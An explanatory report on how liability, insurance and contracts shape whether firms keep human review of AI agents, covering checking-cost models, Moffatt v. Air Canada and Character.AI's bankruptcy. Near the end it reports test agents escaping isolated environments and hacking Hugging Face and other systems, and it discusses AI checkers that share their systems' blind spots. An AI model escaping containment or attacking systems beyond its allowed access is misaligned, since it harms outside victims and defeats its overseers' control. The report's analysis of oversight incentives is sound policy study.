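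McCluskey expects AI to surpass human supervisors as it surpassed chess players. People would make enough mistakes in checking individual decisions that firms would feel pressure to leave those decisions to an AI that seemed to share their aims. But a firm may not learn for years whether its AI actually shared those aims, whereas a chess program's result is clear at the end of the game.

### What an owner delegates as a company grows

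McCluskey's other analogy is an imaginary company, Peter's Paleo Pizza. Its owner begins by making every decision and telling the cooks to follow the recipe exactly. He can grow the business to a few hundred people this way, but by then supervision takes most of his attention. With thousands of employees, he has to delegate. He wants employees to understand how to balance taste against health, and no longer gives detailed instructions about hiring or training.

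He would still keep some limits, such as a cap on long-term development if he thought employees might spend more than a few per cent of the company's resources on it. The company would therefore remain fairly bounded even after he stopped supervising most of its work.

The limits weaken at the next stage. An owner who wants a larger empire than he can manage invests in many companies and rewards them for expected future profits, making little effort to predict how much they will spend on research. Expected future profit is the kind of open-ended goal that Drexler wanted to keep out of AI services, and the investor adopts it simply because he doesn't have enough attention to manage every company himself. Hadfield and Koh similarly compare specifying an AI's goals to writing a contract, which cannot cover every situation that will arise.

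This is the better of the two analogies for supervision, because the owner gives up control once he has more employees than he can watch, before they are better than he is at anything in particular. It is less clear that AI forces the same choice. A company can run many copies of a checking system, which it can't easily do with a trusted manager, and those checks may be cheaper than the owner's time. McCluskey draws only a weak conclusion, that people will postpone the riskiest delegation until AI systems are superhuman. If developers are fairly responsible, he expects human-level services to arrive between a few months and a decade before AI with broad goals.

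### RAND's two worlds

The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, has tried to put a number on what an economy would give up by staying with tools. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, compared two extreme scenarios for 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers more productive but never works by itself. In Agent World, AI systems can replace workers and researchers completely, and can copy themselves. The production equations differ in one term:

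*Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65*

*Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ωN))^0.65*

Here K is physical capital, A is the level of technology, H is the number of human workers and N is the number of AI agents. Each agent does the work of ω people, with ω between 1 and 10. The population limits H, but N grows with spending on computers, so labour stops being scarce in Agent World. Agents also join the research workforce, so A grows faster. Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with different values for the uncertain quantities. The most important uncertain quantity was the number of agents that a given amount of computing can support, which varied a thousandfold.

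| Scenario | Mean annual growth | Median annual growth | Mean GDP in 2045 (no AI = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.00 |
| Tool World | 2.0% | 2.0% | 1.03 |
| Agent World | 5.8% | 4.6% | 3.68 |

On average, Agent World's economy in 2045 is about 3.6 times the size of Tool World's. A few runs with explosive growth account for much of this difference. An economy that grew at the median rate of 4.6% would end up about 1.7 times as large as one that grew at 2.0%. In 2% of the runs, Tool World had the larger economy because the agents were inefficient and short of computing power.

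Sytsma then calculated how much Tool World's other advantages, such as safety, would have to be worth to make up for the lost output. The answer was 2.8 times 2025 GDP for a planner who cares little about risk and 1.2 times for a very risk-averse one. He considers this a fairly low threshold, since preventing a permanent catastrophe could easily be worth more than about a year's output. The incentive to hurry is also large. In the median run, bringing forward by one year the point at which agents can copy themselves was worth about 60% of a year's GDP.

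Sytsma says that the assumptions heavily favour agents. They are that developers have solved the safety problems, that AI can substitute perfectly for human labour, and that the transition causes no unrest. The human population also limits Tool World by definition, so the result was almost certain to favour agents. Shenk (2026), in *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*, found other estimates of AI's addition to annual growth ranging from 0.1% to 30%. In a survey of economists and AI experts quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026), respondents expected growth of 3.5% by 2050 if AI progressed extremely fast, well below Sytsma's average for agents.

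These figures describe a whole economy, and no firm deciding whether to keep a reviewer would receive most of that value. The equations also do not require the agents to have broad goals. The model would give the same growth if all N agents were narrow systems, each doing one kind of work without supervision. It estimates the value of replacing human labour but does not show how tightly firms could bound the replacements.

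### Narrow goals and expensive failures

Much of the case for agents doesn't distinguish autonomy from broad goals. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts a tool told to "send this email" with an agent told to "increase customer satisfaction", and expects economic pressure to favour the agent. Much useful work falls between the two, such as paying refunds of up to $50 under a written policy. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) separates an agent's autonomy from the complexity of its goals and from the set of actions its tools allow. A shop can give an agent more autonomy without making its goals more complex or allowing it more actions.

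McCluskey goes further and argues that the range of things an AI cares about is independent of its intelligence. A very capable system could in principle care only about mathematics, and not about whether anyone switched it off. He admits that this doesn't reassure him about an AI that runs a company, which has to care about the physical world. The narrow-goals reply therefore works well for handling refunds but is much weaker for general management, where describing the job precisely may take more effort than the job is worth.

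He also partly answers Ngo. Parts that people can understand are sometimes a competitive advantage because engineers can repair and build on them more easily, and better software for explaining AI systems would help. But McCluskey was unwilling to bet that this would be enough to keep human-controlled services competitive.

A more valuable product can still lose money. Branwen wrote that investors want "a money pump spitting cash", but a strategy that pays well for years can collapse, as Long-Term Capital Management's did. In the firm's calculation, which uses invented figures, a $100 task has a 5% error rate and costs $30 to review. Suppose that dropping the reviewer also makes the service faster, so customers will pay $150 for it.

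A firm that bears the whole loss makes $55 per task with the reviewer and $45 without, so it should keep the reviewed product, even though it is slower and cheaper. A firm that bears half the loss makes $60 with the reviewer and $95 without. The gain in speed raises the share of the loss a firm must bear for review to pay from a third to almost nine tenths.

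## The case that the result depends on who pays for failures

On a third view, whether competition favors supervised or autonomous AI depends on who pays for failures. Firms will buy checks only if they have to pay for their systems' failures themselves. The economists Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, have developed this view most fully for AI agents. They argue that AI lowers the cost of doing work much faster than the cost of checking it. They expect more and more work to go unchecked unless somebody makes firms pay for the results.

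### Two costs and four zones

The model ranks tasks by how hard they are for a machine. The cost of automating a task is its difficulty divided by the available computing. Computing here also stands for the knowledge an AI system can draw on. If computing doubles, every task costs half as much to automate. A firm automates a task once the cost falls below a person's wage.

The cost of checking follows a different rule:

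*cost of checking = checker's wage × time until the truth comes out ÷ checker's experience*

Some programming errors show up within milliseconds, but the outcome of a venture capital investment takes years to become clear. Catalini and colleagues count the whole wait as checking time, not just the minutes spent reading, because the checker remains responsible until the outcome is known. Experience shortens this time because an expert can often foresee how a decision will turn out. But experts charge more, and one who works twice as fast for three times the wage costs 50% more per check.

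A firm checks a task if the cost is below its review budget, the most it will pay to check one task. Computing appears in the first rule but not in the second, so AI progress makes more tasks worth automating without making any of them easier to check. This creates four zones:

| Zone | Is AI cheaper than a person? | Is a check affordable? | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe industrial | Yes | Yes | Answering a complaint about a wrong delivery, which the order record can confirm |
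| Runaway risk | Yes | No | Writing a retirement plan whose flaws appear decades later |
| Human artisan | No | Yes | Mending a tap, which either still drips or doesn't |
| Pure tacit | No | No | Mentoring a teenager, when nobody will know for years whether it helped |

The danger is in the runaway risk zone, where a firm can use AI without checking its output. For example, a tutoring system might please students by giving them answers when they would have learned more by struggling. The school would see high satisfaction scores, and the damage would show up much later. Catalini and colleagues call such work a "Trojan Horse" externality because it looks like useful output when it arrives.

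Suppose AI is cheaper than a person for 60 tasks out of 100, and a check is affordable for 50, with 40 tasks in both groups. A third of the automated work (20 tasks out of 60) then goes unchecked. The model's main warning sign, the "measurability gap", is 60 minus 50, or only 10. It understates the problem because it subtracts the ten tasks that people can check but AI can't yet do cheaply from the 20 that go unchecked. Catalini and colleagues acknowledge this, but expect the difference between the gap and the number of unchecked tasks to disappear as AI becomes able to do nearly everything.

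### How a firm sets its review budget

The firm's own choices partly determine which zone a task is in, because the firm decides how much to pay for checks. In the model, it chooses the review budget that minimises this total:

*C(B) + ℓ × (1 − τ) × (1 − s(B)) × L*

- B is the review budget, and C(B) is the total amount the firm spends on checking as a result.
- ℓ is liability, meaning what an unchecked failure costs the firm itself. It combines the size of the loss with the share of loss borne.
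- τ is alignment, or how far the agents do what people intended, on a scale from 0 to 1. The misaligned part is therefore 1 − τ.
- s(B) is the share of the agents' work that the firm can afford to check, so 1 − s(B) is the unchecked share.
- L is the amount of work the agents do, or roughly the number of agents.

The first term is the cost of review, and the rest is the firm's bill for failures that nobody caught. A larger budget raises the first and lowers the second. The firm should keep raising the budget until another dollar of review saves only a dollar of liability:

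*C′(B) = ℓ × (1 − τ) × L × s′(B)*

Here C′ and s′ are the changes in spending and in the checked share when the budget rises slightly.

Suppose a firm's agents do 1,000 tasks a day and get 4% of them wrong, and each unchecked failure costs the firm $100 in liability. Checking another 100 tasks would catch four failures and save $400, so it is worth doing if it costs less than that. If liability doubles, the same checks save $800. If the agents become better aligned and get only 2% wrong, the checks save $200. If the firm has no liability, the checks save it nothing, however much damage the failures do to other people. The firm does the easiest checks first and each further check costs more, so it will check more of the work when checking saves it more money.

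Doubling the number of tasks also raises the saving to $800, but this result is less reliable because in the formula the cost of checking does not depend on the number of agents. That is reasonable for monitoring software that a firm buys once. But if an employee has to read each result, twice as many tasks cost twice as much to check, and the firm has no reason to check a larger share of them.

A firm can reasonably spend less on checking better-aligned agents, for the same reason that review stops being worth its cost when errors become rare. But the firm has to know how well aligned its agents are. If failures take years to appear, it may cut its review budget because the agents seem safe.

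Liability also affects how many agents a firm chooses to run. A firm that has to pay for failures might run fewer agents without checking a larger share of their work.

### The older theory of liability

Economists studied how liability affects safety long before AI agents existed, and much of the theory comes from Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School. His *Liability for Accidents* (2008) compares strict liability, under which a firm pays for any harm it causes, with negligence, under which it pays only if it took less care than the courts require.

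Under strict liability, a firm bears the cost of its precautions and of all the harm that still occurs. Minimising that total is also best for society, so the firm takes the right amount of care. In effect, it follows the rule for when review is worth its cost, with its share of the loss at 100%. Shavell (2000), in *On the Social Function and the Regulation of Liability Insurance*, calls a precaution that passes this test cost-justified. Negligence leads to the same care if courts set the standard correctly, because meeting the standard costs the firm less than paying damages.

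Strict liability and negligence differ in how much risky activity they allow. Suppose an AI task earns a firm $1 after the cost of review but still does an average of $2 of harm to strangers. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for the harm, so it would lose money on these tasks and stop. Under negligence, it would pay nothing as long as it did the required review, so it would run as many of these tasks as it could. This is a particular worry with AI because adding agents is much easier than hiring people.

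Neither rule works if the firm escapes paying. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish injurers who are never sued from those who cannot pay the damages. Higher damages can make up for missing lawsuits. If only one victim in four traces the harm to the firm and sues, Shavell would set damages at four times the harm. The multiple might have to be very large for work in the runaway risk zone, where failures appear late and are hard to trace. However, higher damages have no effect on a firm that has already run out of money.

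### Firms that cannot pay

*The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) examines what happens when harm exceeds the injurer's assets. Somebody with $30,000 treats a possible liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, because that is all they can lose. For the same reason, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage. Under strict liability, injurers with very few assets take no care, and those with more assets take more care.

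Suppose a small AI provider could cause a $100 million disaster. Having people review its system's work costs $300,000 a year and lowers the annual chance of disaster from 2% to 1%. The review prevents $1 million of expected harm a year, far more than it costs. But if the provider has only $20 million, it can't pay more than that in damages. Even under strict liability, the review then saves it only $200,000 a year (1% of $20 million), so it skips the review.

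A negligence rule works better here. If the courts would accept the review as sufficient care, a provider that carries it out avoids liability and saves $400,000 (2% of $20 million). On these numbers, review is worthwhile for a provider with more than $30 million in assets under strict liability, or more than $15 million under negligence. A provider with less than $15 million would skip the review under either rule.

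Even the largest developers could be unable to pay for the worst harms. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, Ramakrishnan imagines a developer with less than $1 trillion that can release a model in two ways. Both carry a 1% risk of disaster, but a disaster from the more profitable release would cause $5 trillion in damage, rather than $1 trillion. Strict liability gives the developer no reason to choose the safer release, since either disaster would bankrupt it. Negligence liability does give it a reason, because the safer release's extra precautions might persuade a jury that the developer was not at fault.

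Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability can discourage developers from investigating and disclosing risks. In the review-budget formula, higher liability always leads to more checking, but a real firm might prefer not to look for evidence that could be used against it.

Hadfield and Koh discuss making agents themselves legally responsible. Few legal systems hold people liable for actions they could not have foreseen, and an agent with very general instructions may well do something its user did not foresee. The agent could instead have legal personhood and its own assets, which a court could seize. But unless the agent were required to hold enough money or insurance, this would recreate the problem of injurers who cannot pay, because an agent with $10,000 can lose only $10,000.

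Poor firms have little reason to buy insurance voluntarily. A person with $30,000 who bought $100,000 of cover would spend seven tenths of the premium on losses they would never have had to pay. Compulsory insurance can solve part of this problem, because the firm pays for the expected harm through its premium and may drop an activity that is too risky.

The effect of insurance on a firm's care depends on what the insurer can observe. An insurer could easily confirm that a refund system has a spending limit, but would struggle to tell whether an employee reads each case. If the premium doesn't reflect how carefully employees review cases, a fully insured firm may take less care than an uninsured one that could lose everything it owns.

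Shavell (2005) considers another remedy, requiring firms to hold a minimum level of assets. This reduces the number of firms that take risks they cannot pay for, but it can also exclude useful firms. In Shavell's earlier example, a chemical plant has expected losses of about $100,000 but could do several million dollars of damage. A $2 million asset requirement would exclude owners who could easily afford the expected loss. Courts can also extend liability to a wealthier party that has some control over the injurer. For a small AI provider, this might be the developer that supplies it or a large company that uses its product.

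### When other firms benefit from the checking

A firm may check too little even if it pays for all its own failures, because other firms can benefit from what it learns. Suppose 20 shops use the same refund system, and a $50,000 investigation would find a flaw that costs each of them $10,000. The investigation is worth $200,000 to the shops together but only $10,000 to any one of them, so each would rather wait for another to pay for it.

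In their model, Catalini and colleagues assume that every firm's checking improves the tools and knowledge available to all. Each firm pays the full cost of its own checking but counts only a fraction of the benefit. They want governments to raise that fraction through stricter liability, compulsory insurance and requirements to keep records that others can audit.

In the example, though, stricter liability for the shops would change nothing, because each already bears its whole loss. If the system's provider had to compensate all 20 shops, it would pay for the $50,000 investigation because that would save it $200,000. The result therefore depends on which company pays for a failure, as well as how much it pays. Governments could also fund shared test data and checking tools, as Catalini and colleagues recommend.

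### Why human review may not last

Even firms that want human reviewers may find it hard to keep good ones. Catalini and colleagues argue that human supervision of AI is unstable because automation reduces the supply of people who can do it.

People usually become experts by doing routine work, and AI takes over much of that work first. In the simplified model, experience grows with practice and fades at a constant rate. Halving the amount of practice eventually halves the stock of experience, which doubles the cost of checking if wages stay the same. If practice is halved and experience fades by 10% a year, nearly a third of the stock is gone after ten years. A firm that stops hiring juniors saves money immediately, but the resulting shortage of experts comes much later and affects its competitors too.

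Catalini and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Brynjolfsson and others, which found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI. The losses were mainly in occupations where AI replaced work, while employment held steady or grew where it assisted people. This supports the claim that firms are cutting off the supply of juniors, but it does not show that the remaining experts are getting worse at checking.

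Simulated practice might replace some of the lost experience, much as flight simulators train pilots. But Catalini and colleagues point out that if a simulator can reproduce a task perfectly, AI can learn the task too. Simulation could teach people what is already known without preparing them for situations nobody has seen before, where a human reviewer may be most useful.

Experts also help train their replacements. When an employee corrects a system's refund decision, the correction can become a training example for the next version. An expert could refuse to provide such examples, but somebody else with similar knowledge would probably sell them. Replacing experts is good for the firm if the new system has learned what they know, but dangerous if it has learned only the common cases and the experts leave before an unusual one arises.

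As human checkers become scarcer, firms will be tempted to use AI to check AI. This is cheap, but a checker trained on data similar to that of the system it checks may share that system's errors and fail to catch them. Hadfield and Koh raise a related concern about firms using copies of the same agent, whose mistakes would not cancel out across the economy as unrelated human mistakes might.

Suppose a system gets 5% of its tasks wrong and a checker normally catches 90% of errors. If the checker catches this system's errors at the same rate, errors remain in only 0.5% of tasks. If it shares the system's blind spots and catches only 40% of its errors, they remain in 3%, or six times as many. The firm would record the same number of completed checks in both cases.

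A check that works differently from the system can reduce this risk. A fixed limit on refunds, for example, does not depend on a language model's judgment.

### Weaknesses of the model

Catalini and colleagues offer a theory but do not estimate its main quantities for any firm or industry. There is no agreed way to measure alignment on a scale from 0 to 1. The core model takes wages, review budgets and the growth of computing as given. A later section on the firm's choice of budget only sketches its results and leaves the full treatment for another version. The model therefore suggests that more liability should lead to more checking, but not how much liability would be enough for a firm to keep a reviewer.

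Its claim that checking depends on human time is also partly a matter of definition. Once a machine can do a check, such as an automated software test, the model counts that check as part of doing the work, so "verification" covers only the checks that still need a person. But a firm cares about the total cost of its checks, which could fall sharply even if the human part stayed expensive.

Some work is also much easier to check than to do. Catalini and colleagues give the examples of mathematical proofs and predicted protein structures, where a checker can confirm the answer without understanding how the AI found it. Better monitoring tools could make other work easier to check, by revealing failures sooner or by letting one expert supervise many agents. The model allows for these improvements but does not establish that monitoring will improve more slowly than the agents.

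AI checkers make this uncertainty much larger. When Catalini and colleagues add them to the model, the cost of checking falls as computing advances, just as the cost of automation does. Their pessimism then depends mainly on shared errors, which they model as a penalty that makes agents drift from human intentions faster. They assume this penalty is large but have not measured it. If it is small, cheap AI checks could make much of the runaway risk zone safe, but if it is large, firms will have a false sense of security and may be worse off than if they knew their systems were unchecked.

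Liability also gives a firm a reason to buy whichever check works best, which may not be a person. Hadfield and Koh describe a model in which several decision-makers handle the same case in turn, and each may correct an error or introduce a new one. The last decision should go to whoever has the highest chance of correcting an error relative to the chance of introducing one. Suppose a person corrects 60% of errors and makes 2% of correct answers wrong, while an AI system corrects 80% and makes 4% wrong. The person's ratio is 30 and the system's is 20, so the person should decide last. If the system improves and makes only 1% wrong, its ratio rises to 80 and it should decide last instead. A firm that pays for all of its failures has the strongest reason to make that change.

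## How much of a failure's cost reaches the provider

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight there from Vancouver. According to the site's chatbot, the airline offered reduced bereavement fares, and a passenger who had already travelled could apply for one within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Moffatt bought full-price tickets and applied in time. The airline refused because its policy, described correctly on another page of the site, did not allow applications after travel.

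Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to the tribunal's decision, *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". It ruled that a company is responsible for everything on its website, and that customers do not have to check one part of the site against another.

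Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that should have cost C$979.48, so the tribunal awarded the difference of C$650.88. Interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The airline therefore bore all of Moffatt's loss. But this took 15 months, and it depended on a customer who had kept a screenshot and was willing to argue over a few hundred dollars. If 50 passengers had lost the same amount through the same answer and only Moffatt had made a claim, the airline would have paid C$812 for about C$32,500 of harm, or 2.5%.

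Such a small award gives a company a reason to correct its chatbot but hardly any reason to have a person check the answers. If each check cost C$3, C$812 would pay for about 270 checks. Correcting the wrong answer once is much cheaper. A year before the ruling, an Air Canada employee had told Moffatt that the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot.

The bad publicity may have cost more. Business Law Today, an American Bar Association publication, notes that the ruling did not come from a court but cites coverage in the *Washington Post*. If the stories lost the airline only 100 bookings, each worth C$100 in profit, the lost profit would be 12 times the award. These figures are guesses, and they would not apply to a company that customers had never heard of or could not avoid.

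### Who can be sued in the United States

An American harmed by an AI system relies mostly on tort law, the largely judge-made rules about compensation for injuries. Ramakrishnan expects tort law to remain the main law for advanced AI until governments regulate how companies develop and release their models. The most general claim is negligence, which requires the victim to prove that the company was careless.

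Ramakrishnan favours negligence but wants courts to extend it in two ways, both to cover losses that a developer may now escape. One would give a claim to people who suffer only economic or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a person would in committing a serious wrong. For example, an agent that empties a stranger's savings account injures nobody physically, so under the present rules the developer might owe the stranger nothing.

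The other concerns proof. A victim can usually see what a model did but not whether its developer was careless in training or testing it. Ramakrishnan would let the case go to a jury without further evidence of carelessness if the model did something resembling a crime or clearly failed to perform as safely as people could legitimately expect.

Product liability law already has a rule of this kind for products that malfunction. But he finds limits to its scope, including for models that a developer releases as open source or uses only internally. He also thinks its focus on consumers suits general-purpose models poorly, because they can affect many people who never bought them.

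The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in its defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law took effect on January 1, 2026, according to EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup*. In the refund case, it would apply to the shop as well as the developer.

The defence might otherwise have had some force. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that systems that learn can behave in ways that neither their developers nor the companies using them could foresee, and that courts may then struggle to apply the usual ideas of foreseeability and blame. The California Senate Judiciary Committee listed the state's labour federation as a supporter of the bill, and the technology trade group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce as opponents.

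The change is small, however, and the law firm Baker Botts calls the prohibition "narrow but targeted". A defendant can still argue that its system did not cause the harm, that it could not have foreseen it, or that somebody else was partly at fault. If an AI assistant buys an unwanted plane ticket to Japan, as in Shavit and colleagues' example, the company running it can still blame the developer or the user, though not the assistant itself.

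Foreseeability is likely to matter most for the most autonomous systems. A shop can foresee that a refund system will sometimes pay the wrong person, but it might not be liable for the harm done by an agent with very general instructions, which is harder to foresee. That would give companies a perverse reason to prefer broad instructions. A court could still hold that anyone who releases an unpredictable system should expect some harm from it, even if they can't say what kind.

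### The European rules

The European Union will soon make it much easier to win compensation for some kinds of harm. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats software as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and the developer of an AI system as its manufacturer. Liability is strict, but the victim still has to prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them. The rules will apply to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*.

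Several of the rules make it easier to prove a claim about a complicated system. A court presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't disclose evidence the court has ordered, or if the product obviously malfunctioned. Where the technology makes proof excessively difficult, the victim need only show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely, and doesn't have to explain how the AI works. The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

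Under the directive, a warning does not excuse an unsafe product. A company that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes, and for defects in later updates under its control. But it can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. This exception could matter a lot for new kinds of AI failure, although member states may remove it for particular types of product.

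The main limit is on the kinds of loss that count:

| What goes wrong | Can the victim claim under the directive? |
|---|---|
| A chatbot causes a medically recognised psychological injury | Yes |
| An agent destroys a family's photographs, which have no backup | Yes, for the material loss |
| An agent destroys a company's customer records | No, because only individuals can claim |
| A chatbot gives a passenger wrong information about a fare | No, because the loss is purely economic |
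| A system discriminates against a loan applicant | No, because discrimination alone doesn't count |

A victim may still have a claim under other laws, as Moffatt did. But most of the mistakes a refund system could make would cost people only money, so the directive gives the system's provider little new reason to check for them. The directive would also do little about the bad retirement plan in Catalini and colleagues' runaway risk zone, because the loss is economic and claims normally expire ten years after the product reaches the market (25 years for injuries that are slow to appear).

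The directive covers software but not information, such as the content of an e-book, and courts will have to decide how this distinction applies to harmful advice from a chatbot. A developer might argue that the advice is information, while a victim would reply that the software that produced it was defective.

The rules will also take time to have much effect. Products already on the market stay under the old law, and Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) predicts that the two systems will run side by side for a while. But a product counts as new if an update or the system's continued learning changes it substantially. National governments have also been slow to adopt the rules. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* reported in June 2026 that only Hungary had passed its implementing law, and Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026)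 noted on December 4 that Ireland had not published a draft. Britain is considering a similar change, but its Law Commission will not make final recommendations until late 2027, according to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026).

A second European law, the AI Liability Directive proposed in 2022, would have helped people whose claims depend on showing fault. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, it would have let courts presume that a company's fault caused the harm and order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. The European Commission abandoned it in February 2025 because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. The Commission formally withdrew the proposal that October. Baker McKenzie (2026) concludes that fault-based claims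 now generally depend on each country's own tort law. The rejected loan applicant must therefore show fault without the help that an injured consumer will get.

### A company that ran out of money

A claimant who wins gets little if the company can't pay. Character.AI, a Californian company whose app lets people talk to invented characters, was valued at $1 billion in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Disney strikes $20-million deal for Character.ai's assets* (2026). Parents then sued it, alleging that its chatbots had harmed their children and contributed to two suicides. Google, which had a licensing deal with the company, was also sued in several of the cases. The two companies agreed to settle in January 2026, as Law360's *P.J. v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* records, so no court decided whether the chatbots had caused the harm.

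States brought cases too. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) accused the company of marketing its app as harmless entertainment when the app encouraged self-injury and psychological manipulation. Pennsylvania sued in May because one of the chatbots had allegedly claimed to be a licensed psychiatrist and given a fake licence number, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

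Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. By then it had reached preliminary settlements with five families, according to CNA's *US states seek children's data protections in Character.AI bankruptcy*. F-NEWS's *Character.AI ist insolvent*, a German article that cites Reuters, says the settlements were not final and the families had not received the money.

The News International's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy, agrees to $20M disney asset sale* reports that the company estimated both its liabilities and its assets at between $50 million and $100 million. CNA's *Character.ai to sell app and ongoing business for $24.7 million cash* reports that, if a judge approves both deals, a new company will buy the app and ongoing business for $24.7 million and Disney will pay $20 million to license the technology. Together the deals would raise $44.7 million in cash, less than the lowest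 estimate of the liabilities.

If the liabilities came to $75 million and the company had no other assets, its creditors would receive about 60 cents on the dollar on average, before bankruptcy costs. The families could get less, because secured lenders are usually paid first. Google is the kind of wealthier party that Shavell had in mind, and it can afford to pay its part of the settlements whatever happens to Character.AI. Families harmed by a company without such a partner could collect only from that company.

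The company might well have failed without the lawsuits, so its bankruptcy doesn't prove that unsafe AI is unprofitable. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month, or about $100 million a year, and it blamed the cost of computing and staff as well as its legal expenses. A young company losing money at this rate is also hard to deter. Running out of cash in a few months is more pressing than a lawsuit that may end in damages several years later, and companies usually attract more cash by growing.

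The people who ran the company did not necessarily bear the cost of its failure either. Investors presumably lost a great deal, but Disney agreed to hire most of the employees.

The lawsuits and public pressure led the company to introduce new limits for minors, including on open-ended chats. It did not have a person supervise every conversation, which would hardly have been possible when active users were spending an average of two hours a day with the chatbots. Legal pressure therefore made the product more bounded but not closely supervised. The states want the buyer to keep improving the product's safety features, and their lawyer told the bankruptcy court that they didn't want past events to be repeated under a new owner.

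### When agents attack another company

The other large case involves a much richer company, which had not yet given its agents to customers for the work in question. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The nonprofit evaluator METR, in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026), found that about 700 of some 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

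California sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*. AB 316 allows defendants to dispute foreseeability, among other arguments. If the law applies here, OpenAI can't argue that its agents acted autonomously, but it can argue that it had no reason to expect the attack.

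This failure was much easier to trace than the slow effects of a chatbot on its users. The victim, Hugging Face, was a technology company, an outside investigator examined the incident, and a state government took up the case. But some of the usual routes to compensation would be weak. As a company, Hugging Face could not claim under the EU's product directive, even for a similar attack after December 9. Ramakrishnan points out that American product liability is also doubtful where a developer uses a model only internally.

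Public enforcement may fill part of this gap. Bloomberg reported on December 4, according to Reuters, that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that agents had escaped from test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to an August article in The Next Web. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could face a fine of €300 million, even if its victims lost far less or never sued.

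These proceedings are evidence that a visible failure attracts legal attention, but none has produced a penalty, so they don't yet show that failure is expensive. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think a research exemption puts this kind of testing outside the EU's law. If they are right, the law would not cover some of the riskiest things a developer does.

### What contracts do with the loss

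Even when a victim gets paid, the company that pays may not be the one whose mistake caused the harm. Software contracts commonly contain a liability cap, which limits what the seller must pay the buyer if the product fails. They may also contain an indemnity, a promise by one company to cover claims that third parties bring against the other.

Suppose a shop pays $20,000 a year for its refund system, and the contract caps the provider's liability at one year's fees. If a failure costs the shop $500,000, the provider pays $20,000, or 4% of the loss, and the shop bears the rest.

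The cap can also reduce what the provider will spend on prevention. If the yearly chance of such a failure is 2%, halving it would save each shop's business an expected $5,000 a year but save the provider only $200 per shop. Across 1,000 shops, the improvement is worth $5 million in all but only $200,000 to the provider, so a provider that cared only about its legal bill wouldn't spend $1 million on it. The shops would gladly share the cost, but they can't retrain the model themselves. They can only lower the refund limit or have an employee approve the payments. A cap can therefore keep human review in place at the shop while weakening the provider's reason to make the system safer.

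An indemnity can have the opposite effect. If the provider promises to pay for its system's mistakes, it has more reason to prevent them, and the shop has less reason to keep its reviewer. But the promise is worth only what the provider can pay, so even a generous indemnity from a company in Character.AI's position would give the shop little protection.

Under the EU directive, no contract can limit what a company owes an injured person. If a developer and the company that built its model into a product are both liable, the person can claim the full amount from either, and the two companies can then settle how much each pays. A manufacturer that uses a small software company's component may agree not to recover the money from that company. This protects small companies from ruin but weakens their incentive to find defects.

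Air Canada also argued that the contract terms in its tariff excluded liability, but it never gave the tribunal those terms, so the tribunal found that it had not proved this defence. The case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen to a company that did submit its terms.

### What insurers cover and what they check

Insurance can shift the loss again. In *Insuring the Fallback*, Bauer (2026) reports that since January 2026 some general liability policies, which cover businesses against claims by other people, have excluded harm from generative AI. At the same time, insurers have begun to sell cover specifically for AI, with total limits per organisation in the eight figures.

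An exclusion makes a company that can afford to pay its own claims bear more of the loss, so it has a stronger reason to check its system's work. A company with few assets could not have paid much itself, so the exclusion mainly takes away money its victims might have received. The specialist policies would help those victims, but a $50 million policy would cover only 1% of a $5 billion loss.

Insurers affect human oversight more through what they ask firms about than through how much cover they sell. Bauer considers firms that use AI, such as radiology practices and auditors, whose clients can't tell from a polished report whether anyone at the firm could still have caught a serious mistake. A firm can promise to pay if an error gets through. The promise costs less for a firm with practised staff, which expects to pay less often, so making it can show clients that the staff are good. But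 if an insurer takes over the promise and charges every firm the same premium, the promise costs a careless firm no more than a careful one.

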